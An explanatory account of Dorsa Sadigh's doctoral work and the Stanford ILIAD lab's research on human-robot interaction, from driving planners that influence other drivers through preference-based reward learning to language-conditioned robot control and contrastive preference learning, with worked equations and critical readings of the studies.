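# The Stanford ILIAD Lab and Dorsa Sadigh's academic career

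## Sadigh's doctoral work at Berkeley: from proving cars safe to modelling drivers

Dorsa Sadigh, who joined the Stanford faculty in 2017, leads the university's Intelligent and Interactive Autonomous Systems Group (ILIAD), which designs algorithms for robots and other AI agents that work with people. The group's initial ideas came from her doctoral work at the University of California, Berkeley, where she set out to prove that self-driving cars are safe and came to think that much of the difficulty came from the people driving around them.

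Sadigh did all her university studies at Berkeley. She received a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer sciences in 2012, according to her speaker biography in UC San Diego's *Towards a Theory of Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, and completed her doctorate in summer 2017. In her dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), she credits Sanjit Seshia with drawing her into research and Shankar Sastry with taking a chance on her after a pitch she made in a campus elevator in 2012. Seshia and Sastry advised her and co-chaired her committee, which also included Francesco Borrelli and Anca Dragan.

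Sadigh first worked on formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers write the requirement in a temporal logic, a notation for claims about time such as "whenever a pedestrian steps out, the car eventually stops". An algorithm then looks for a controller that always meets the requirement, treating the search as a game between the controller and an environment that can make the worst possible moves. If the environment has a winning strategy, no such controller exists, and the strategy shows how the requirement can fail.

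In *Dorsa Sadigh*, a first-person profile from Stanford Engineering, Sadigh recalls that theory alone did not excite her and that she joined a lab studying whether it was possible to prove autonomous cars safe. She spent the first three years of her doctorate on that question, then concluded that one of the biggest obstacles was understanding how people interact with such cars and how the cars influence them.

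The dissertation gives the technical reason. Autonomous cars of the time relied on crude assumptions about other drivers, such as that they were disturbances of limited size or would hold their current speed. Sadigh cites two of her own earlier papers on safe control among the examples. A car that plans this way can only keep clear of everyone. It waits for a gap that may never open, and at an intersection it sits still because it has no way to prompt another driver to go first.

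Dragan, a roboticist, joined the Berkeley faculty near the end of Sadigh's doctorate, and the two worked closely together on modelling people. Sadigh's earlier advisers and mentors had all been men, and she told Stanford Engineering that she first saw a professorship as attainable when she watched Dragan build a research group.

### The 2016 driving planner

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues treated other drivers' reactions as something a car could use in its planning. A car that edges into the next lane changes what the driver in that lane does. If the planning software can predict that reaction, it can choose manoeuvres to bring it about.

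To predict what a driver will do, Sadigh models the driver with a reward function, a formula that scores how good a trajectory is. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as a few seconds of driving. The score is a weighted sum of five hand-written features: distance from the road's edges, position in the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading, and closeness to the other car. To set the weights, Sadigh collected demonstrations by recording one person driving in a simulator with several autonomous cars on fixed routes. She assumes that drivers are roughly rational, so that the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its reward. The learning algorithm then picks the weights that make the recorded driving most likely. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it infers the reward from behaviour.

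In a later overview, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh groups the technique with imitation learning. Imitation learning covers methods that train a policy, the rule that turns what a robot observes into its next action, to copy demonstrations. But this technique learns a reward function, which the planner can use in situations that were not in the demonstrations.

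Because the car and the driver both pursue rewards, their interaction is naturally described as a two-player game in which neither player knows exactly what the other wants. Sadigh gives two reasons for not solving this game. The computation is prohibitive even when states and actions are discrete, and no known method handled continuous ones. The solution would also describe people poorly, because they do not compute equilibria while driving. Even with unlimited time, a solver would find several equilibria and have no clear way to choose among them.

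So she simplified it to a leader–follower game. The car commits to a short plan, and the driver responds as well as possible to that plan without trying to influence it in turn. Write *x* for the current state of the road, *r* for the car's planned steering and acceleration over the next few time steps, and *h* for the driver's. The planner then has one optimisation inside another:

```
driver's response:  h*(x, r) = the h that maximises R_H(x, r, h)
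car's plan:         r*       = the r that maximises R_R(x, r, h*(x, r))
```

For each candidate plan, the inner line gives the driver's predicted response under the learned reward R_H. The outer line scores the plan and that response together under the car's own reward R_R. The car executes only the first step of the highest-scoring plan, then plans again from the new state.

The outer line contains only the car's reward, R_R. The car uses the driver's reward to predict what the driver will do, but gives no weight to the driver's convenience when it chooses a plan unless a designer includes that in R_R.

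Solving the inner problem afresh for every candidate would be slow, so the method also computes how the driver's best response shifts when the car's plan shifts a little. At the driver's optimum the slope of R_H with respect to *h* is zero, and it has to remain zero after the shift. Differentiating that condition gives

```
dh*/dr = −[∂²R_H/∂h²]⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂h∂r
```

A standard optimiser can use this slope to improve the plan directly, and the planner runs at close to real time.

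The simplification works only if the driver can guess the car's next moves, which is plausible over a short time, and is not trying to outwit the car. Sadigh concedes that the model would fail in adversarial encounters but defends it as good enough for everyday ones.

The car's manoeuvres came from the reward it was given, and nobody programmed them. When rewarded for slowing the other driver down, the car merged in front. When rewarded for moving the driver sideways, it straddled two lanes, so the driver moved into a third. At a four-way stop, it backed up slightly, and the other driver went first. Innovators Under 35's *Dorsa Sadigh* (2021) described the same behaviour as cutting drivers off and swerving at them until they changed lanes.

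Ten people, all with at least two years' driving experience, tested the planner in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the car's reward covered only the ordinary driving goals of avoiding collisions and keeping up speed. The experimental condition added a term for the car's intended effect on the human driver.

| Intended effect | What people did | Test result |
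|---|---|---|
| Slow the driver down | Drove more slowly than in the control condition | F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Move the driver left or right | Shifted to the intended side in both versions | F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| Let the driver cross first | Went first significantly more often | χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

The participants reacted in the predicted direction but did not match the simulated driver exactly. Each person drove many times, so the very small p-values mostly reflect how consistently these ten people reacted and are weaker evidence about drivers at large. The study measured only whether the car got the intended reaction, not whether people found the manoeuvres acceptable or whether the manoeuvres would make a real road safer. Similarly, *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), which cites the planner's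 2018 journal version among controllers of this type, observes that researchers tend to judge new designs by measures centred on the automated car. Sadigh lists the simple simulator and the restriction to a single human driver as limits of her study. She thought the second was more serious, because it was unclear how even to state the problem once several drivers react to one another.

Using a single set of weights for every driver is another weakness, which the next chapter of the dissertation partly addresses. There the planner keeps a running probability that the driver is attentive rather than distracted, and updates it after each reaction. It also adds a bonus to the car's reward for any action likely to reduce the uncertainty. As a result, the car tests the driver by nudging towards the next lane, because an attentive driver will brake or speed up and a distracted one will probably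 carry on.

Eight participants drove either with their eyes on the road or while playing a game on a phone. In both conditions, probing identified their state more accurately than passive watching. However, Sadigh had constructed the two driver types herself, making the distracted one by lowering the weight on avoiding collisions. She also reports that the car's reward function was not good enough, and that in some runs the car came dangerously close to the human's vehicle or hit it.

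### Learning a reward function from comparisons

Demonstrations are often hard to get. Few people can steer the seven joints of a robot arm at once, and a driver can show how she drives but not how she would like her car to drive. Scores are no easier to get, since hardly anyone can say whether a lane change deserves a six or a seven. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used a simpler kind of question, the preference query, in which a person sees two trajectories that start from the same situation and says which is better.

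As before, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the task is to find the weight vector *w*. Let φ be the features of trajectory A, added up over time, minus those of trajectory B. Let *I* be +1 if the person chooses A and −1 if the person chooses B. People make mistakes, above all when the options are close, so the method treats an answer as evidence of limited strength:

```
P(answer | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−I · (w·φ)))
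new p(w)      ∝ old p(w) × P(answer | w)
```

Before the first question, every weight vector of length one or less is equally likely. The length limit has little effect, because rescaling *w* does not change which trajectory scores highest.

For example, suppose only two weight vectors are possible, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with probability one half. The first describes someone who cares only about feature one, and the second someone who cares only about feature two. The query has φ = (1, −1), so trajectory A has one unit more of feature one and one unit less of feature two than the other trajectory. The person picks A. For the first vector, w·φ is 1, so the probability of that answer is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. For the second, w·φ is −1 and the probability is about 0.27. Because the two vectors were equally likely at the start, these are also their new probabilities. A second such answer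 would change them to about 0.88 and 0.12.

The working version of the algorithm uses a slightly different factor, min(1, exp(I · (w·φ))), which makes sampling faster. The factor is 1 for every weight vector that agrees with the answer and less than 1 for the rest. In the example, the factors are 1 and 0.37, which again rescale to 0.73 and 0.27.

The other half of the method is active learning, which means choosing the next question so that its answer is expected to teach the most. Sadigh measures this by volume removed, the amount of probability that the update strips away before rescaling. Nobody knows the answer in advance, so the algorithm looks at the less informative of the two possible answers and picks the query for which even that one removes as much as possible:

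```
choose φ to maximise  min{ E[1 − f_φ(w)],  E[1 − f_−φ(w)] }
```

Here f_φ is the update factor if the person picks A, f_−φ is the factor if the person picks B, and E is the average over the current beliefs about *w*. With the two vectors above and the working factor, the query (1, −1) removes about 0.32 whichever option the person picks. The query (1, 1) scores zero because both vectors favour A, so the expected answer would remove nothing.

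The difference φ also has to come from two trajectories that a car could drive. The method builds each query from scratch by adjusting the cars' starting positions and controls until the score stops improving, whereas earlier methods typically chose queries from a fixed list.

Leaving aside errors from sampling and imperfect optimisation, the algorithm is guaranteed to remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best possible questioning strategy, provided that it may ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For 95 per cent of the volume, that is about three times as many. The proof uses the first update rule, under which volume is an imperfect measure of information. Two identical trajectories, with φ = 0, get the highest possible score of one half under that rule, although the answer would provide no information. The working factor gives such a pair a score of zero.

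Sadigh tested the algorithm on a simulated ideal user who answered according to hidden weights, and measured how closely the learned weights pointed in the same direction. The algorithm did significantly better than one that did not optimise its questions (t(1999) = 122.4, p < 0.0001) and one that searched a fixed set of questions (t(1999) = 35.4, p < 0.0001). In a further test, the algorithms could work with feature differences alone and did not have to produce drivable trajectories. Building questions from scratch then no longer helped, so its advantage over searching a fixed set lies in handling the cars' dynamics.

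In the usability study, each participant answered ten questions, and the algorithm started from the same reference weights for everyone. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, driving produced by their learned weights, by a slightly altered version and by a very different one. They tended to prefer the driving from the learned weights. But most of them ended up with nearly the same weights, so the study did not show that the method could fit a car to an individual. Sadigh attributed this to the features and the simulator, which is plausible, but ten answers from a shared starting point also leave little room for individual preferences to show. The group's later preference methods nonetheless built on the algorithm.

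### Safety guarantees and wrong models of people

The second part of the dissertation returns to proofs. Its main new tool is Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic, which Sadigh developed with Ashish Kapoor at Microsoft Research. Engineers use ordinary signal temporal logic to specify requirements on quantities measured over time and to calculate the margin by which they are met or missed. If a car must stay more than 3 metres from an obstacle for three time steps, and the distances are 5, 4 and 3.5 metres, it meets the requirement with a margin of 0.5 metres, the smallest of the three margins. But a robot can only estimate where the obstacle is. In the probabilistic version, a requirement can include a classifier's output and its uncertainty, so an engineer can require a drone to avoid a collision with at least a given probability as its sensors update their estimates. An optimiser then searches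 for controls that satisfy the formula over a short horizon and repeats the search as new data arrive. Sadigh tried it on simulated driving and on quadrotors.

A guarantee of this kind depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. Sadigh warns near the start of her dissertation that robots can easily endanger people by relying on inaccurate models learned from data. In a later chapter on the problem, she goes further and assumes that the learned model of a driver will be inaccurate, because the data are incomplete, the designer may have left out a feature, and the person on the road may differ from the people who gave the demonstrations.

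Her response was falsification, a search for human behaviour that makes the controller fail. Suppose a driver's true reward function never differs from the learned one by more than some bound δ. The search looks for the driver's actions that are worst for the car, among all actions that would be optimal under some reward function within the bound. Checking every such function is impossible, but Sadigh proved that checking a single inequality is enough. Actions qualify exactly when their learned reward falls short of the learned optimum by less than 2δ, because the true and learned rewards can differ by δ for those actions and by another δ for the ones that the learned function ranks best. A companion algorithm estimates δ by querying individual people.

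This is less useful when δ is large, and an outside test suggests that it can be. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) took a driver model from the literature, also learned by inverse reinforcement learning, and trained it on recorded motorway traffic. The recordings contained no collisions and no cars leaving the road, but the model produced one or the other in more than 41 per cent of cases. With errors that large, a bound wide enough to include real drivers would also allow much driving that no real person would do, and the search would find crashes almost everywhere.

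## The group's founding and first research programme, 2017 to 2021

Sadigh joined the Stanford faculty in 2017, but neither Stanford ILIAD's homepage nor its news log, *News*, gives the group's founding date. The homepage has a column of season labels, newest first, that ends with Winter 2018. This presumably means early 2018, since the label comes after two for Fall 2018. The log begins on 1 September 2018 with the acceptance of a paper at the Conference on Robot Learning, and an entry of 5 October announces a new website.

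The group now states its mission on its homepage as developing theoretical foundations for human-robot and human-AI interaction. It designs learning and control algorithms using tools from game theory, cognitive science, optimisation and representation learning. It also works on practical robotics, so that robots can safely "coordinate, collaborate, compete, or influence humans". The early papers mostly continued two lines of research that Sadigh had begun at Berkeley: using people's comparisons to learn what they want, and predicting how people and robots affect each other.

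### Repairing the preference method

Sadigh's 2017 algorithm made the person wait after every answer while it updated its estimate of the weights and searched for a new pair of trajectories. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) aimed to shorten this wait in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Erdem Bıyık, a doctoral student in electrical engineering, later led much of the group's work on preferences.

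Their method prepares ten questions at a time. It draws 500,000 random pairs of trajectories in advance, scores each pair by how uncertain the answer is, and keeps the best 200. The highest-scoring pairs tend to be near copies of one another, so asking the top ten would waste most of the questions. The most successful of four selection rules, successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two most similar questions among those left and discards the less informative one, until ten remain.

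| Simulated task | Seconds per question, one at a time | Seconds per question, batches of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79.2 | 5.5 |
| Lunar lander | 177.4 | 4.1 |
| Mountain car | 96.4 | 3.8 |
| Swimming robot | 188.9 | 4.1 |
| Ball tossing | 149.3 | 3.9 |

The comparison is not quite even because the batch method chose from trajectories sampled beforehand, while the older method built each question from scratch. Bıyık and Sadigh concede that this may bias the times, but argue that the older method would still be slow because it has to resample the weights after every answer.

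Batching is faster but requires more questions, because the algorithm cannot use the first answer in a batch to choose the second question. With batches of ten, the 2017 guarantee on volume removed takes ten times as many questions to reach, although that worst case assumes that nine in every ten questions provide no information. In a simple linear test system, asking one question at a time yielded the most learning per question. On the lunar lander and ball-tossing tasks, it did worse than batching, perhaps because its optimiser settled on poor questions.

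Ten people also answered 150 questions on the driving and ball-tossing tasks. Their driving preferences were again similar, except that two people were more tolerant of collisions or near misses. In the tossing task they disagreed about which basket to aim for, and the learned weights reflected this. Ten answers had not separated the drivers in the 2017 study, and 150 hardly did better, so the similarity was probably due in large part to the driving task itself.

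#### Starting from a demonstration

The 2017 algorithm also began with no idea of what the person wanted, and a comparison between two trajectories yields at most one bit of information. A demonstration contains much more, despite the drawbacks that had led Sadigh to use comparisons instead. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, used demonstrations to find the rough region of the right weights and comparisons to narrow it down. Their method, DemPref, replaces the uniform starting belief with

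```
p(w | demonstrations) ∝ exp(β · w·Φ_D),   for |w| ≤ 1
```

where Φ_D is the sum of the features over all the demonstrations and β expresses how far the designer trusts them. The preference queries then proceed as before.

In simulation, one demonstration and ten queries gave the same accuracy as the older algorithm reached with 30 queries in driving, 35 in the lunar lander and 20 with a robot arm. More demonstrations did not always help. With the arm, three gave worse results than one because they were poor and concentrated the starting belief in the wrong place. Another variant guards against this by keeping the demonstration among the options in each query until the person prefers something else. It helped most when the first demonstration was bad.

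Fifteen people then trained a real seven-jointed arm to reach a goal around an obstacle. They used both DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 queries, and inverse reinforcement learning from five demonstrations. They rated the DemPref robot better at the task and preferred that system for future training (p = 0.0201 for each). The robot trained on demonstrations alone often made no attempt to reach the goal because it had learned to weight avoiding the obstacle too heavily. But participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), and several complained of waiting about 45 seconds for each query. The study did not test queries alone, so the evidence that a demonstration reduces the number of queries needed comes from the simulations.

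Bıyık's dissertation, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), later included a proof that the most efficient order is to use demonstrations first and then actively chosen comparisons.

#### Questions that people can answer

The most basic repair changed how the algorithm scores questions. The 2017 objective, volume removal, favours questions whose answers the algorithm cannot predict, even when they are unpredictable because the person has no basis for choosing. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If any speed up to 10 metres per second is possible, splitting the range in half means asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better, which a person cannot judge.

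They proved that the flaw already visible with two identical trajectories, which get volume removal's top score, applies to questions with any number of options. The method had worked in practice because its optimiser usually got stuck on some other question first. They replaced the objective with information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights, which can be written as a difference:

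```
information gain = H(answer) − E_w[ H(answer | w) ]
```

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when the algorithm cannot predict the answer. The algorithm subtracts the second term, which is high when even a person whose weights are known would hesitate.

The earlier example with two equally likely weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), shows the difference. Here are three possible questions, each with its feature difference φ.

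| φ | Volume removal | H(answer) | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), identical | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| (1, −1), close | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| (4, −4), far apart | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

Under the exact choice rule, which the 2019 proof and experiments used, volume removal gives all three questions the same score, while information gain gives the highest score to the one that is easiest to answer. With the factor that Sadigh's 2017 program used instead of the exact rule, volume removal would also have ranked the questions correctly, but only by accident.

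Bıyık and colleagues also let people answer "About Equal" and added a stopping rule. The designer assigns each question a penalty, based for example on the time it takes to answer, and the algorithm stops when no remaining question is expected to yield enough information to outweigh its penalty.

In simulations with 100 random sets of weights, information gain learned faster than volume removal in all four tasks. Fifteen people then tried the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve worked with a real robot arm. Each answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method produced them. They found the information-gain questions easier in every task (p < 0.005). In the two simulations, they also preferred the resulting behaviour (p < 0.05). This matters more, because a question can be easy without being useful. The approach still depends on an accurate model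 of when people find a choice hard.

In August 2021 the group released *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a Python library that gathers these methods. A researcher can combine demonstrations, comparisons or full rankings with any of five rules for choosing questions, and can ask the questions one at a time or in batches. The first version still assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features known in advance.

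### An objection to learning the weights

The aim of maximising information gain is to learn the weights precisely, but users care about the robot's behaviour. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) object that many different weights can produce the same behaviour, so questions that distinguish between them are wasted. For example, a weight on distance from cyclists hardly affects the behaviour of a car that will only use motorways. Bıyık and Dragan, who helped build the earlier methods, are among the co-authors.

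The paper credits Nils Wilde, Dana Kulić and Stephen Smith with showing in 2020 that information gain can be the wrong objective when the aim is to find the best trajectory. In their alternative, people choose between trajectories that are each best under a different plausible reward function, in cases where relying on the wrong function would lead to a much worse result. APReL already included this method in 2021, but the method requires a planner that can find the best trajectory for any reward weights.

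Ellis and colleagues instead let the designer choose a measure *f* of how well two reward functions agree. The algorithm then looks for the question whose answer should leave the remaining plausible reward functions in the closest agreement:

```
choose Q to maximise  E_answer[ E_w,w′[ f(R_w, R_w′) ] ]
```

Here *w* and *w′* are two independent draws from the beliefs that would result from the answer. If *f* measures whether two reward functions rank trajectories the same way, questioning can end once all plausible reward functions produce the same ranking, even if their weights differ. Information gain is the special case in which *f* measures certainty about the weights.

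Rewards learned with the new rule transferred to new settings up to 85 per cent better than those learned with information gain. In one test, the system learned where a feeding robot should hold a spoon by asking about one make of arm, then applied the answer to another. In a second, it learned a standard of writing quality from comments in a veterinary forum and applied it to a philosophy forum. All the experiments involved such a change of setting, where the objection is strongest, and simulated users gave all the answers. The results support the claim about wasted questions, but they do not show whether real people would find the new questions as easy to answer.

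The 2024 paper also corrects a theoretical claim. *Asking Easy Questions* had said that choosing one question at a time by information gain has a guarantee like the one for volume removal. Ellis and colleagues write that no such guarantee is known, citing a later journal article by Bıyık and others.

### People who avoid risks

The preference methods and the Berkeley driving planner both assume that the better an option is, the more likely people are to choose it. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), Kwon, Biyik and colleagues dropped this assumption for choices that involve risk. The usual model allows for random errors, but these can at most make a worse option as likely to be chosen as a better one. The model therefore cannot describe people who reliably prefer a safe option with a lower expected reward.

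Kwon and colleagues turned to cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics that changes how both rewards and probabilities enter the choice:

```
usual model:       P(a) ∝ exp(θ · Σ p_i R_i)
risk-aware model:  P(a) ∝ exp(θ · Σ π_i v(R_i))

v(R) = R^α for gains,   −λ(−R)^β for losses
```

The parameter θ sets how consistently the person picks the higher-scoring action. When α and β are below 1, each extra unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before, and when λ is above 1, losses count for more than gains. The π_i are distorted probabilities, which typically give too much weight to rare outcomes and too little to common ones.

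One of their experiments asked people to stack cups into a tower with a robot arm. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so its expected score was 21. The usual model predicts that people will choose the unstable tower. If α is 0.5 and the probabilities are left undistorted, the stable tower is worth √20, or about 4.5, and the unstable one only 0.2 × √105, or about 2, so the prediction changes to the stable tower.

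Most of the 50 people who took an online survey chose the stable tower, and only the risk-aware model reproduced this. This is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because Kwon and colleagues scored both models on the same choices they had used to fit them, and the risk-aware model has more parameters to adjust.

The laboratory test is more convincing because it measured how the robot's model affected the work. Ten people each built one tower with a robot that used the usual model and one with a robot that used the risk-aware model, and they chose the stable design in 75 per cent of trials. The robot with the usual model kept reaching for the cup that the person wanted. With the risk-aware robot, people finished sooner (t(9) = 2.89, p < 0.05) and the arm travelled less far (t(9) = 2.24, p < 0.05), though their preference for working with it fell just short of statistical significance.

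A survey about traffic lights helps to show when the risk-aware model is useful. Thirty people imagined approaching a yellow light in a rental car, with a $500 ticket for running a red light and a fine for returning the car late. Most said they would stop whether the chance of red was 95 per cent or 5 per cent, although stopping was the worse choice at 5 per cent. The risk-aware model predicted the answers better only at 5 per cent. When one option was clearly better, people chose it 93 per cent of the time. The robot also has to know the rewards and probabilities the person faces, and the main experiments covered only single decisions.

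### Influencing a partner who changes

A robot needs more than an accurate model of a single decision when people change their behaviour in response to it. Annie Xie, Dylan Losey and colleagues addressed this problem in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, which won the best paper award at the 2020 Conference on Robot Learning. According to Stanford ILIAD, the award committee called it "a compelling solution to a difficult problem".

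The 2016 driving planner predicted each movement of the other driver. Xie and colleagues instead assumed that a partner follows some hidden strategy during an encounter and may switch to another before the next. Their robot does not need to predict every movement, only a short list of numbers that stands for the strategy. The Stanford AI Lab's explanation of the method sets out how the robot learns this:

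1. An encoder, a neural network, takes the record of one encounter and predicts the partner's strategy in the next.
2. A decoder takes that prediction and tries to reconstruct what happened in the next encounter, including the rewards the robot received. Training the two together makes the prediction carry the information that matters, without anyone labelling the strategies.
3. Reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour by trial and error, trains a policy that chooses actions from the current state and the predicted strategy.

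The last step leads to influence because the policy maximises reward over a series of encounters. If it maximised reward only in the current encounter, it would just respond to the partner's predicted strategy. Over a series, it can earn more by acting now in a way that leads the partner to a more favourable strategy later.

In the physical test, the robot played air hockey, defending against an opponent with three strategies that differed in where it shot. The opponent's next choice depended partly on what the robot did last time, so the robot could influence where the next shot went. If blocking shots on one side earned more, the robot did better by drawing the opponent towards that side, whereas a purely reactive robot would only learn to predict the next shot and block it. In the hockey game and several simulated tasks, the method outperformed the alternatives and learned to influence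 the other player. An opponent with three strategies is much simpler than a person, who might notice the pattern and exploit it.

Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) used influence for a narrower purpose. Their algorithm, presented in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, steers the partner towards a strategy that stays the same. A partner who keeps changing makes learning difficult, because what the robot learned earlier may no longer hold.

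Whether it is acceptable to steer people in this way depends on whose interests it serves. Stanford HAI, the university's centre for human-centred AI, presented the 2020 research as a way for robots and people to adapt to each other for their "mutual benefit". The Stanford AI Lab described an agent that influences its partner to maximise rewards over repeated interactions. These descriptions agree only when the partner also gains from what the robot is rewarded for. In air hockey the players' interests are opposed, so success there does not show mutual benefit. A stable partner is easier for a robot to work with, but a person may have good reasons to keep changing. Mutual benefit is a sensible condition for influencing people, but designers would have to build it into the reward and then check with the people affected.

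### Assistive arms and mixed traffic

The group also worked on other kinds of interaction in the same years. Stanford ILIAD's *Publications* lists a series of papers with Ramtin Pedarsani and Daniel Lazar on roads shared by human-driven and autonomous cars, including ways to route the autonomous cars to reduce congestion. Another series, much of it led by Losey, helped people control assistive robot arms through simpler, learned controls. In 2021 the group extended this work with LILA, which added spoken or written instructions to make clearer what the person wants the arm to do, according to Stanford ILIAD's *Foundation Models*.

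## The turn to language models and large robot models, 2021 to 2026

The group's early methods learned from people's answers to questions an algorithm designed, and each answer carried little information. From 2021, the group relied increasingly on language, which lets a person state a goal directly, and on large collections of demonstrations. LILA, the 2021 controller for assistive robot arms, used small amounts of both language and demonstration data.

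### An instruction that changes what a joystick does

The arm in the LILA experiments had seven joints, but the user controlled it with a two-axis joystick. A conventional controller makes the user switch between modes, each of which moves or turns the gripper in two directions. The group's earlier controllers instead learned from demonstrations what the two axes should do at each position of the arm. Karamcheti, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) point out in *LILA* that the arm's position does not always show what the user wants to do. When the gripper is beside a jug of milk, the user may want to lift the jug, push it aside or pour from it, and two axes cannot cover all of these.

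LILA therefore takes an instruction as well. Write *s* for the state of the robot, *u* for the instruction, *a* for the arm's full movement and *z* for a pair of numbers:

```
training:  z = Enc(s, u, a),  then  Dec(s, u, z) ≈ a
in use:    a = Dec(s, u, z),  with z from the joystick
```

During training, an encoder compresses each demonstrated movement into two numbers, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the movement from them. When someone operates the robot, the joystick supplies the two numbers to the decoder. After the instruction "pour the milk into the cup", one axis might control the jug's tilt and the other its height.

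People phrase the same request in many ways, so the system replaces each new instruction with the most similar one from its training data. This handles rewording but not new tasks, because a request for something the robot never learned is also replaced with a familiar one. The user still holds the joystick, so they can stop if this happens.

Ten university students tried LILA on five breakfast tasks, such as moving a cereal bowl to a tray. Each did two of the tasks with LILA, with mode switching and with an imitation-learning policy that received only the instruction. LILA learned from 15 demonstrations per task and the imitation policy from 30, because with 15 the policy could not even reach for objects. LILA had significantly higher success rates than both alternatives (p < 0.05), although its rate fell steeply at the last step of a task, which required pouring or other fine movements.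 It matched every instruction to the right task for four of the five tasks, and 67 per cent of instructions for the fifth. The study does not show how well LILA would suit people with physical disabilities, for whom the group designs such arms.

Participants also wanted to correct the arm while it moved, by saying things like "a little to the right". The group followed this up in a 2023 paper on spoken corrections.

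### A written description in place of a reward function

LILA used language to help a person steer a robot, whereas Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, used it to train an agent that acts alone. Their system gives the language model GPT-3 a text with four parts: a description of the task, the user's objective, an account of what the agent just did, and a question about whether this met the objective. The user states the objective either as a description or as a few examples with explanations. A short program converts the model's yes or no into a reward of 1 or 0, which the agent learns from by reinforcement learning.

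Kwon and colleagues tried this on three kinds of task. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the agent accepts or rejects the offer, for instance by rejecting anything below 30 per cent. In matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma, the objective was a known concept like equality. In the third task, the agent negotiated over books, hats and balls in a given style, such as stubborn. To measure accuracy, the team wrote exact definitions of the objectives but kept them out of the examples.

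| Task | Correct rewards: language model / baseline | Agent accuracy: language model / baseline / true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | 91% / 67% | 90% / 67% / 100% |
| Matrix games | 61% / 19% | 88% / 54% / 100% |
| Negotiation | 90% / 50% | 80% / 33% / 84% |

In the matrix games, the baseline was the same language model without the objective. In the other two tasks, it was a conventional classifier trained on the same examples. Agents in the matrix games were more accurate than their rewards because an agent needed to find only one correct outcome, while the language model had to identify all of them without error.

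Much of the advantage came from explanations, which the classifier could not use. With ten labelled examples of the ultimatum game and no explanations, the classifier did about as well as the language model. With one example and an explanation, the language model stayed accurate, but its accuracy dropped by about 32 per cent without the explanation. In the negotiation task, the classifier needed hundreds more examples to match the language model.

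Ten people then chose their own negotiating styles, including "polite" and "ambitious", and labelled three examples each. They rated the resulting agents 3.72 out of 5 for matching the style, against 1.56 for agents trained on the reversed labels (p < 0.001). Because the comparison agents were trained to do the opposite of what users wanted, this shows that the users' agents followed their general direction, but it is weaker evidence that they learned finer distinctions. A yes-or-no reward also cannot rank one polite negotiation above another.

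### Training a policy directly from comparisons

The group continued to work with comparisons, which had become central to chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons and then use reinforcement learning to find a policy that scores well on it. In *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), which appeared at a 2024 conference, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues object to both steps.

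Hejna and colleagues object to the reward model because they think it misrepresents how people judge. Suppose a robot earns a reward only for reaching a goal, and a person watches two clips in which it fails, one where it moves towards the goal and one where it moves away. Both clips earn zero, so a model based on total reward predicts no preference, but a person would surely prefer the first. The researchers assume instead that people judge by regret, meaning how far each action falls short of what the best policy would do. They also object to reinforcement learning because it is slow and unstable over long sequences of actions.

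The regret assumption makes it possible to skip both steps. In a standard version of reinforcement learning that also rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied, the merit of an action and the probability that the best policy gives it are tied together:

```
A*(s, a) = α · log π*(a | s)
```

A* is the action's advantage, or regret with the sign reversed, π* is the best policy, and α sets how much variety counts. A policy's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the missing reward. Each clip gets a score, and training lowers the following loss:

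```
score(clip) = Σ γᵗ · α · log π(a_t | s_t)
loss        = −log[ e^score(preferred) / (e^score(preferred) + e^score(rejected)) ]
```

The discount γ makes later actions count for less. The loss is small when the policy is much more likely to take the actions in the preferred clip than those in the rejected one. For clips of a single action, with α and γ equal to 1, if the policy gives the preferred action a probability of 0.5 and the rejected one 0.25, the fraction is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. Changing the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.15 raises the fraction to 0.8 and lowers the loss to 0.22. This is the same logistic rule that Sadigh used in 2017, with the policy's log-probabilities in place of the weighted features.

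With unlimited comparisons from people whose choices fit the regret model, the method provably finds the best policy. With limited data, many policies fit equally well, including some that favour unrecorded actions. To choose among them, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected clip's score by a factor below 1, which favours policies that choose recorded actions.

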